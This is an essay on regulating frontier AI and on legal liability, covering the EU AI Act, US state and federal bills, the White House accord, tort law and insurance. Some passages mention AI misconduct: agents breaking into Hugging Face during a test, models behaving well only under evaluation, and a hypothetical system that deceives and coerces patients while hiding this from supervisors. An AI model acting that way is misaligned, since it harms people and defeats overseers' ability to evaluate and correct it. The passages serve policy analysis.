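Regulation can be expected to achieve more than pledges like Anthropic's, mainly because a law can bind every developer at once. Legislators in Europe and several American states have now passed such laws, so the theory can be compared with some practical experience.

### How a common standard removes the reward for haste

A law sets a safety standard for every developer and bans the sale of models that fall short of it. An inspector or auditor checks each model, and a developer that breaks the rule pays a penalty larger than whatever it gained. If all of this works, developers gain no advantage by neglecting safety, and a company that wants to be careful can do so without falling behind its competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such a rule encourages invention, because companies that cannot sell without certain safety measures have a reason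 to develop them.

A penalty deters less when offenders are less likely to be caught. In the example of the two developers, a penalty above 4 made both firms careful only because it was certain. If inspectors catch one offender in three, the penalty must exceed 12 to deter a firm that weighs the average outcome. Regulators with poor inspection therefore need very large fines, which courts may reduce and governments may hesitate to impose on a national champion.

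A ban on sale is stronger than most fines, because a developer that cannot sell its model has no head start to exploit. It also applies to foreign developers that want to enter the market. However, a ban at the point of sale does not cover testing or a developer's use of an unsold model for its own research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so during a test. The auditors that Bengio and colleagues propose would have access from the start of development and could catch such problems earlier.

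### What the overviews ask of a regulator

The demand for rules before a disaster is the hardest to meet, because legislators usually act in response to events. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring partly attributes a recent wave of American state laws to concern about break-ins by AI agents. Those laws came before any catastrophe, as the overviews recommended, but visible incidents helped bring them about, and gradual automation produces no comparable incidents to prompt legislation.

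Hendrycks and colleagues also want regulators to have their own staff and to avoid depending on any one source of expertise, such as large companies. This independence requires funding. A draft federal law of June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's office for testing AI, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) shows how far private spending exceeds public budgets by noting that Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017. An office with $100 million a year can employ good people, but it will struggle to know as much about a model as the company that built it.

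The demand for data documentation has come closest to being met. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to record why they assembled each dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, and how they use and maintain it. They argue that careless use of hateful or personal material contributes to the frenzied pace of development. European law and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish a summary of their training content. These summaries help copyright holders and researchers, but they probably have little effect on the race between developers, since a developer can write one after training with little delay.

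### Licences, safety cases and triggers

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it acts. The regulator may first test the product, inspect the premises or examine a plan for managing risk, and can later withdraw permission. The American government considered something similar in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that officials discussed requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and that the president's chief economic adviser compared the idea to the review of new drugs. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, the president instead ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release.

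A safety case would give a licensing office something to judge. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. The developer would list the ways the model might help, describe its safeguards, and report what happened when skilled testers tried to get that help with the safeguards switched off. The claim must be falsifiable, so a single successful attempt would disprove it. The government would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to look for flaws in the argument.

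Bengio and colleagues put the burden of showing that models are safe on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails at a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one, or after further training. They also think safety cases are politically workable among people who disagree about the future of AI, because if progress is slow, models will have limited abilities and developers will find it easy to show that they are safe.

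The method suits dangers that lie in the model itself, but it would be hard to use for enfeeblement, because a developer does not know which firms will use its model, how many employees they will dismiss, or what other systems they will buy. A case that society will not come to depend on the model would require predicting how thousands of customers will behave. The developer could also truthfully add that these customers would depend on a rival's model if its own did not exist.

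If a requirement takes effect at a certain capability, nobody needs to predict when AI will reach it. But capability is difficult to measure, so most laws use the amount of training computation as a substitute. This becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training methods became 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train could be matched after two and a half years with about a tenth as many. A fixed threshold would then miss systems as capable as those it was meant to cover, unless the regulator could lower it or name further models itself.

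### Private regulators with a public licence

Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI when they wrote, propose private regulators to fill the gap in money and expertise. A government would decide what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies and non-profits would apply for a licence to regulate by showing that their methods achieve it. Every firm that builds or deploys the technology would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch.

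If one of these regulators oversaw self-driving cars, it might require access to the vehicles' data, use machine learning to find risky behaviour, alter the cars' software, and collect fines. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but all would have to achieve the results set by the government, which would test the regulators and could suspend their licences. Officials might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand firms.

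Private regulators may win customers by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield accept this risk and rely on governments to measure results and punish failure, so their design still needs a competent state, though in a different role. They cite the credit rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis as an example of how badly private oversight can fail, and the certification of medical devices and the regulation of British legal services as more hopeful examples.

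Another difficulty is the small number of firms. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI has nearly as few developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names five companies that the June draft's threshold would cover. A regulator with two of them as clients would have a strong reason not to offend either.

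There are far more deployers than developers, and applied to them the idea could also address diffuse harms. One result that Clark and Hadfield would let governments set is a limit on traffic congestion, which no single car causes. They suggest that officials could estimate how much each regulator's clients contribute to it. In principle, a government could treat dependence on AI in the same way, for example by requiring that hospitals in a region be able to work for a week without it. But this would be harder than limiting congestion, which is easy to measure, because there is no agreed measure of dependence yet.

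The June draft borrowed part of this scheme. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes "independent verification organizations", government-licensed private bodies that would audit the largest developers every six months. The auditors would have access to a company's records, staff and systems, but they would check whether the company was following its own safety plan rather than whether it achieved a result chosen by the government, which is Clark and Hadfield's central safeguard. A developer with a modest plan could therefore pass every audit.

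### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation is the precedent the overviews cite most often, and parts of it apply to AI. In both industries, a few companies sell complicated products worldwide to people who cannot judge their safety. Regulators can examine a design before the public relies on it, and they can require companies to report faults so that others learn from them. Aircraft makers already write safety cases. When one aircraft shows a defect, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, and an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw it even faster.

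AI is less similar to nuclear power and aviation in how well engineers understand the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that engineers build nuclear reactors on well-understood principles and test the components to extremes, while even the makers of AI systems cannot explain how those systems work internally. Aircraft engineers know what loads a wing must bear, and making a wing bigger does not give it new abilities, as sometimes happens with AI models. AI systems that seem to have mastered a task can also have serious hidden flaws. Programs had been beating the best human players of the board game Go for years before researchers found a trick that let amateurs beat one of the strongest programs.

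Clark and Hadfield recall that carmakers installed software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance to pass them. Engineers planned that deception, but Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced AI system might behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards without anyone having planned it. A regulator would then learn less from inspecting an AI system than from inspecting an aircraft, which cannot recognise a test.

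Leading developers also replace their models within months, whereas an aircraft type may stay in service for decades. A review that took as long as certifying a new airliner would often finish after the model was obsolete. Even aviation has struggled to keep its inspectors independent. Clark and Hadfield count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the failures of regulation that governments share with industry.

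The overviews leave out the most useful part of the precedent, which is that air safety law also governs the use of aircraft. Airlines need certificates, and pilots need licences and recent practice at the controls, even though automatic systems do much of the flying. The practice requirement guards against enfeeblement in a single profession. It works because the state already licenses pilots and because a pilot's loss of skill can kill passengers. An equivalent rule for accountants or planners would apply to deployers, and laws about frontier developers contain no such rule.

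### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules for general-purpose models. They apply from August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

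The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the technical paperwork unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

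The EU AI Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. Providers do not have to wait for approval, so these rules are not a licensing system.

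These duties could partly cover gradual automation. The definition of systemic risk on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", and providers must consider risks that come from a model's use. A regulator could therefore ask a developer to assess whether its model might make public services dependent on it. But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which excludes ordinary models. Developers also don't control how many clerks their customers retain.

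Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules intentionally or negligently, withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. If a company made more profit than that by rushing, even the certainty of a maximum fine would not remove the incentive, although the company might also fear bad publicity. The cap can be a larger share of turnover for a small developer, since 15 million euros would be 15 per cent of a turnover of 100 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

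In the United States, the binding rules come from states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the state laws require developers to explain in a plan how they manage risk, to report critical incidents and, in Illinois, to undergo safety audits. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has since added SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a process for validating auditors. These laws make developers' conduct easier to see and compare, but they don't regulate deployers' decisions to replace staff.

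Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The June draft split into eleven bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. These developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements.

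The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk also excluded slow failure. It covered foreseeable risks that a model would cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. A country's loss of the ability to run its own tax office would not qualify. The draft did provide for research on AI's effects on jobs, but this placed no duty on firms that replace people with AI.

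Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A developer that hands its research to AI is deploying its own product, so these requirements would depend on how much work people have handed over. They would apply to only a few companies, but automation at those companies could speed up automation everywhere else.

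### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for all these steps. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

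Of the four parts of effective regulation, the accord has two, a loose standard and a check. It makes nothing a condition of sale and provides no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A company could choose an undemanding auditor, and a company that dropped out would face only embarrassment. The competitive pressure that led Anthropic to replace its pledge could affect all six signatories.

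The accord has one advantage over a single company's promise, because each signatory can expect its main American rivals to do roughly the same. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legislation would avoid much of this risk, because companies can obey the same statute without making an agreement with one another.

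Crowell & Moring also note that the accord is presented on behalf of companies "training and deploying frontier models", a much larger group than its signatories. Even a deployer that adopted it would promise only that its systems behave as intended, so a firm that replaced staff with software that reliably did their work would comply in full.

The table sets out whom each measure covers and how close it comes to gradual automation.

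| Measure | Who is covered | Main requirements | Closest approach to gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Information for companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most advanced models | Testing, reduction of risk, incident reports | Assessment of harm to society as a whole |
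| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Safety plans and incident reports, with audits in Illinois | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | A process for validating auditors | None |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Safety plans, incident reports, outside review | Proposed audits of AI systems that build new models |
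| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None |

### Pressure on the regulator

Technology firms have argued mainly for a single national standard in place of many state ones. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about 561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence about costs, but it shows how a government could acquire a financial interest in rapid automation.

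Lobbying has had mixed results. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that the trade group had asked him to veto. But Colorado replaced its 2024 act, which placed duties on deployers of high-risk systems as well as on developers, with a version based on giving notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, and no court had yet ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

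A federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that a patchwork of state rules would endanger America's lead in the AI race. Governments here face the same collective action problem as firms. European legislators, under similar pressure, have postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

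A legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development. Another of its principles, which bears more directly on automation, is that states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Almost all the work that firms automate is lawful when people do it, so this principle could hinder a state that wanted to tax the replacement of staff or make firms keep some human capacity.

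None of these attempts had become a statute by early December 2026. The executive order, the framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission cannot abolish state laws by themselves, though the task force can sue. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate deployers and users. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not published the full text and Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

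Both sides have a case on whether federal law should override state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate held on 1 December. Matt Schruers, president of a trade group, complained that states might define AI products differently, and that some require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to freezing state law for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A strong federal standard would best address the race between developers, since it would bind them all at once. A weak one that displaced stricter state laws would give them less reason to be careful than they have now.

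Critch and Russell compare AI with oil and tobacco, two industries that fought regulation long after scientists had shown the harm they did. Tobacco illustrates resistance from companies with money and a product to defend, but oil is more like a gradual AI failure because whole economies depend on it. A government that restricts oil meets resistance from drivers, farmers and manufacturers as well as from oil companies. Similarly, a regulator that tried to curb AI after most firms relied on it would face opposition from those firms, many of which would have no staff left to take over the work. This is a reason to regulate early, even though there will be less evidence to support the rules.

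### The case against regulating developers

Regulation can delay useful work. Bengio and colleagues themselves expect that AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards, and regulation could postpone these benefits. The length of the delay depends on the rule. A requirement to report incidents causes almost none, whereas a licensing requirement could hold back a valuable model for as long as the licensing office took to decide. Licensing is therefore easier to defend for the few systems that might cause irreversible harm than for AI in general.

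Critics also fear that regulation will protect the large companies it is supposed to restrain, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost 10 million dollars a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that takes in 50 billion. Schruers made a similar point about conflicting state laws, saying they could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Large developers may even welcome regulation that their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with.

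The June draft's main duties applied only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the European exemptions protect many open-source projects. These provisions meet much of the objection about small firms, but they help less when a company is just above the revenue threshold. The June draft also allowed fines of up to a million dollars per violation per day. Over a year, one continuing violation could cost a company at the threshold 73 per cent of its revenue, but would cost a company with 50 billion dollars in revenue less than 1 per cent. Fines in proportion to revenue would fit the overviews' call for rules that do not favour firms with more resources.

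Having fewer developers might make the race safer, since additional teams usually increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a small group of protected companies would have more money for lobbying, and a regulator would find it harder to refuse a licence to one of the few suppliers that banks, hospitals and ministries relied on.

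## Legal liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay if its product hurts someone but lets it decide how to be careful, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance what a careful developer would do. The overviews treat liability as a support for regulation, but the law professor Gabriel Weil gives it the main role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people sue over injuries even if they have no contract with whoever caused them. Weil argues that AI companies understand their systems better than any agency does, and that they will use this knowledge to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it.

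### What a firm saves by being careful

Suppose a precaution costs a developer 1 million and cuts the chance of a 100 million harm from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents 1.5 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. A developer that never pays for harm gains nothing from the precaution and skips it, but one that must compensate its victims in full saves 1.5 million on average, a net gain of 0.5 million. Full liability therefore turns the externality into a private cost without any official needing to know that the precaution exists.

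This works only if the developer expects to pay for most of the harm. If it would go bankrupt after paying 50 million, the precaution saves it only 0.75 million. If it has plenty of money but only one victim in five can prove that its system caused the injury, it pays 20 million and the precaution saves it 0.3 million. It skips the precaution in both cases, because with these figures it takes care only if it expects to pay more than about 67 million, or two-thirds of the harm.

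Competition raises that threshold. Suppose the precaution also delays a product, and a firm that delays while its rival does not loses 2 million of profit to that rival. This transfer doesn't change the firms' combined profit, but it raises the cost of the precaution to 3 million for each firm, twice what each would save in damages. Both firms therefore skip the precaution and face average damages of 2 million each. If both had taken it, each would have spent an average of only 1.5 million, including the remaining damages. A court would have to award more than 200 million for a harm of 100 million to make both firms take the precaution.

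Damages that match the harm can therefore correct an externality without stopping a race. Weil accepts that liability may not fully capture race dynamics, and suggests that exemptions from competition law and agreements between countries could help slow a race.

### Strict liability and negligence

In a negligence case, the court decides whether the precaution was reasonable. Here the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, so a firm would have to pay for an accident only if it had skipped the precaution. Victims bear the remaining risk, worth 0.5 million on average. Strict liability leads the firm to take the same precaution but also makes it pay for the remaining risk, which can change its decision to launch the product. A product that earns 0.3 million after the cost of the precaution is worth launching under negligence but not under strict liability.

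Strict liability also rewards firms for inventing precautions. A court that judges reasonable care will usually look for well-established practices, and Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what care a very technical activity requires. His research summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that American victims generally have to identify a reasonable step that the company failed to take, and that refraining from building or releasing the system does not count.

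Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place and worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. He replies that strict liability discourages only products whose risks outweigh their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful kinds of AI directly. His argument is convincing when a developer collects most of the benefit its product creates. But a cheap diagnostic model for poor countries may earn its developer only a small share of that benefit, and full liability could keep it off the market without a subsidy.

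Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards strict liability backed by insurance, while Bengio and colleagues propose liability for foreseeable and preventable harm, which is closer to negligence. But Bengio and colleagues include harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying that the behaviour was unexpected. They would also make developers liable if claims in their safety cases later proved false, which would give developers a reason to be honest with less-informed regulators.

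American courts already apply strict liability to uncommon activities that carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and of rubble that hits a passer-by when someone blasts dynamite. Frontier AI development might qualify if judges accept the evidence that it is dangerous. Routine office automation almost certainly would not, because it is common and does not physically injure anyone.

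### What a claimant has to show

A successful claim usually needs an injured party, a defendant, a causal link between them, and a loss that the law compensates. For example, all four are present when a hospital's scan-reading system misses a tumour. The patient can sue the system's maker and perhaps the hospital. Experts can re-examine the scan and estimate how much earlier treatment would have helped. Courts have long experience of calculating damages for illness.

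The table compares that case with three kinds of harm that gradual automation might cause.

| Case | Injured party | Defendant | Causation | Loss the law compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scan-reading system misses a tumour | The patient | The maker, perhaps the hospital | Experts can reconstruct it | Yes, as personal injury |
| A reliable system replaces a clerk | The clerk | The employer or the vendor | Usually clear | No, unless the employer broke a contract or employment law |
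| Radiologists can no longer read scans unaided | Future patients | Many vendors, hospitals and medical schools | Thousands of choices over many years | Not until a patient comes to harm |
| Many firms' trading systems together set off a crash | Investors | All the firms, or none | No single system may have been necessary | Rarely, because the loss is only financial |

Liability remains difficult to establish in the radiologists' case even after someone gets hurt. Suppose the scan-reading systems fail for a week and a patient dies because nobody at the hospital can read a scan. In a negligence claim, the court would judge the hospital largely by what other competent hospitals do. If none of them still employs people who can read scans unaided, the hospital would have a good defence, because the legal standard of care can decline along with the skill.

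Causation is the main obstacle to liability when many systems interact. Courts normally consider whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If twenty trading systems contributed to a crash and any nineteen of them would have been enough, each firm can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its system. Judges sometimes make exceptions when several wrongdoers have each done enough to cause the harm, but firms whose systems worked as designed may not be wrongdoers.

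### Losses from ordinary competition

The clerk's claim fails, even though the loss is real and the employer could foresee it, because courts do not treat a loss through fair competition as a legal wrong. English judges took this view as early as 1410, when they ruled against two Gloucester schoolmasters who had sued a rival whose new school drove down their fees.

There is a good economic reason for the rule. When a bakery opens across the street from an older one, most of what the older bakery loses goes to the new one and to customers, who get cheaper bread. If the new bakery had to compensate the older one, it would be paying for a loss that society as a whole had not suffered, and few people would open a bakery. Courts would also face claims from businesses that lost sales to better products.

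The reasoning is weaker when the losses do not cancel out, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of automation. But a court hearing the clerk's case would need a model of the whole economy to tell this kind of loss from the older bakery's. Each firm's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, as in the example of the hundred deployers.

Competitive pressure can also cause physical harm for which the party that created the pressure is not liable. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that anyone can download, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI responds by working faster and less carefully, and OpenAI's next system injures people. The victims might be able to sue OpenAI but could not plausibly sue Meta, even if the injuries would not have happened without Meta's release. This is because the law requires a reasonably direct connection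 between an act and a harm, called proximate cause. Weil calls such harms "legally noncompensable" and concludes that open models may need direct regulation.

### European law

The European Union adopted one of its two initial proposals and abandoned the other, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove their cases. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the European Commission proposed in September 2022 that courts should presume a causal link in some circumstances, unless the defendant disproved it, and should be able to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Parliament had asked in 2020 for a stronger rule, strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. That rule would have made some deployers liable, though only for the harm their systems did.

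In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, although the proposal was already in trouble. The official notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

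The argument reopened in 2026, when incidents involving AI agents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system reaches the market (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wanted the rules to cover testing and development, and compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament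 Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

The surviving measure is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning those that lack the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

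Several provisions address the weaknesses in the worked example. A claimant who presents a plausible case can make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its effect, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. More than one victim in five might then succeed. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, victims can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. A manufacturer that can still update its software cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect in the software appeared after the sale.

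The directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers may try to use this defence often, because they cannot fully explain how their models work. Claimants can respond by citing the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules. Under the recitals in the version published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm which that behaviour causes. How strict the directive is for AI will depend largely on how courts reconcile the defence with the recitals.

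For gradual automation, a more serious limit is the kinds of damage the directive covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Financial loss alone does not count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent, and that the directive does not cover lost money. A displaced clerk has an even weaker claim, because the product that replaced them was not defective. Claims also normally expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A profession could take longer than ten years to lose its skills.

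The directive comes closer to covering harm from interacting systems. It requires courts assessing a product's safety to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them. Someone hurt because a smart lock and a fire alarm interfered with each other could benefit from both rules, but investors who lost money in a market crash could not.

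The directive will also take time to have an effect. Member states must write it into national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten others had published drafts. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless their makers substantially modify them. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

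### California's rule on autonomous AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It matters for gradual automation because it covers deployers as well as developers. If companies could avoid liability by letting a machine make a decision, they would have an extra reason to remove people from the process.

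The law leaves every other defence in place, so a company can still dispute causation, claim that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The law also does not create a new kind of claim. It does not help a clerk who loses a job to a reliable system, because the employer does not deny having made the decision.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil's best-known proposal deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. He writes in the magazine Noema that once a company is bankrupt, further harm makes no difference to its finances. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of a disaster before it happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where much worse harm appears to have been possible.

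He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deception and coercion and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer harm worth $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost a trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive a further $20 million. In total, the company would pay 201 times the harm it had actually done.

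That sum would cover the full risk only if every system of this kind led to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect on the company's decision, and many companies could not pay $20 billion. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.02 per cent, the extra damages should be $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

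American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, hesitate to make them a large multiple of the actual harm, and have never based them on injuries that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. He also admits that the method fails if small accidents rarely precede large ones, and that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Both problems are severe for a slow failure, because systems that do their work well may never lead to a lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

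Compulsory insurance addresses bankruptcy more directly. Suppose the developer in the worked example has only 50 million but must insure itself for 100 million. An insurer that charged only for expected payouts, and could check whether the developer had taken the precaution, would charge 2 million without it and 0.5 million with it. The precaution again saves the developer 1.5 million. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the model.

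A legal duty to insure gives insurers some of the power of a licensing office. They have a financial reason to judge risk accurately, but they usually rely on records of past accidents, and no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. If insurers cannot price a risk, they may exclude it from their policies, and the duty to insure would then amount to a ban on the activity.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to buy insurance and, in return, limited their liability. Weil rejects this model for AI. In the worked example, a legal limit of 50 million would weaken the incentive just as bankruptcy does. Even unlimited insurance does not help with diffuse harm, because an insurer pays only what a court would have made its customer pay.

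### Market shares and compensation funds

Some victims know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on such a case involving DES, a drug that many companies sold in the same form. It allowed women whose mothers had taken the drug to claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. A similar rule could help people injured by a fault common to many AI systems. It might also divide the cost of a market crash among trading firms, if a legislature first decided that the firms should pay for such losses.

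Sharing the cost in this way compensates victims better than it encourages care. Suppose a firm with a fifth of the market could take the precaution that prevents 1.5 million of harm. It would save only 0.3 million and its rivals would save the rest, so it skips the precaution. The rule also requires a recognised injury, which the clerk does not have.

A compensation fund can pay people who have nobody to sue. The revised Product Liability Directive lets member states use such funds when the liable companies are insolvent or no company is liable, though only for injuries from defective products. The American Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, financed by a tax on coal, pays disabled miners when officials cannot find a responsible mining company. A legislature could create a similar fund for workers displaced by AI, specifying which losses qualify and requiring no proof of wrongdoing. The fund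 could replace a clerk's wages for a time. Lost skills would be harder to remedy, because money cannot restore a hospital's ability to read scans.

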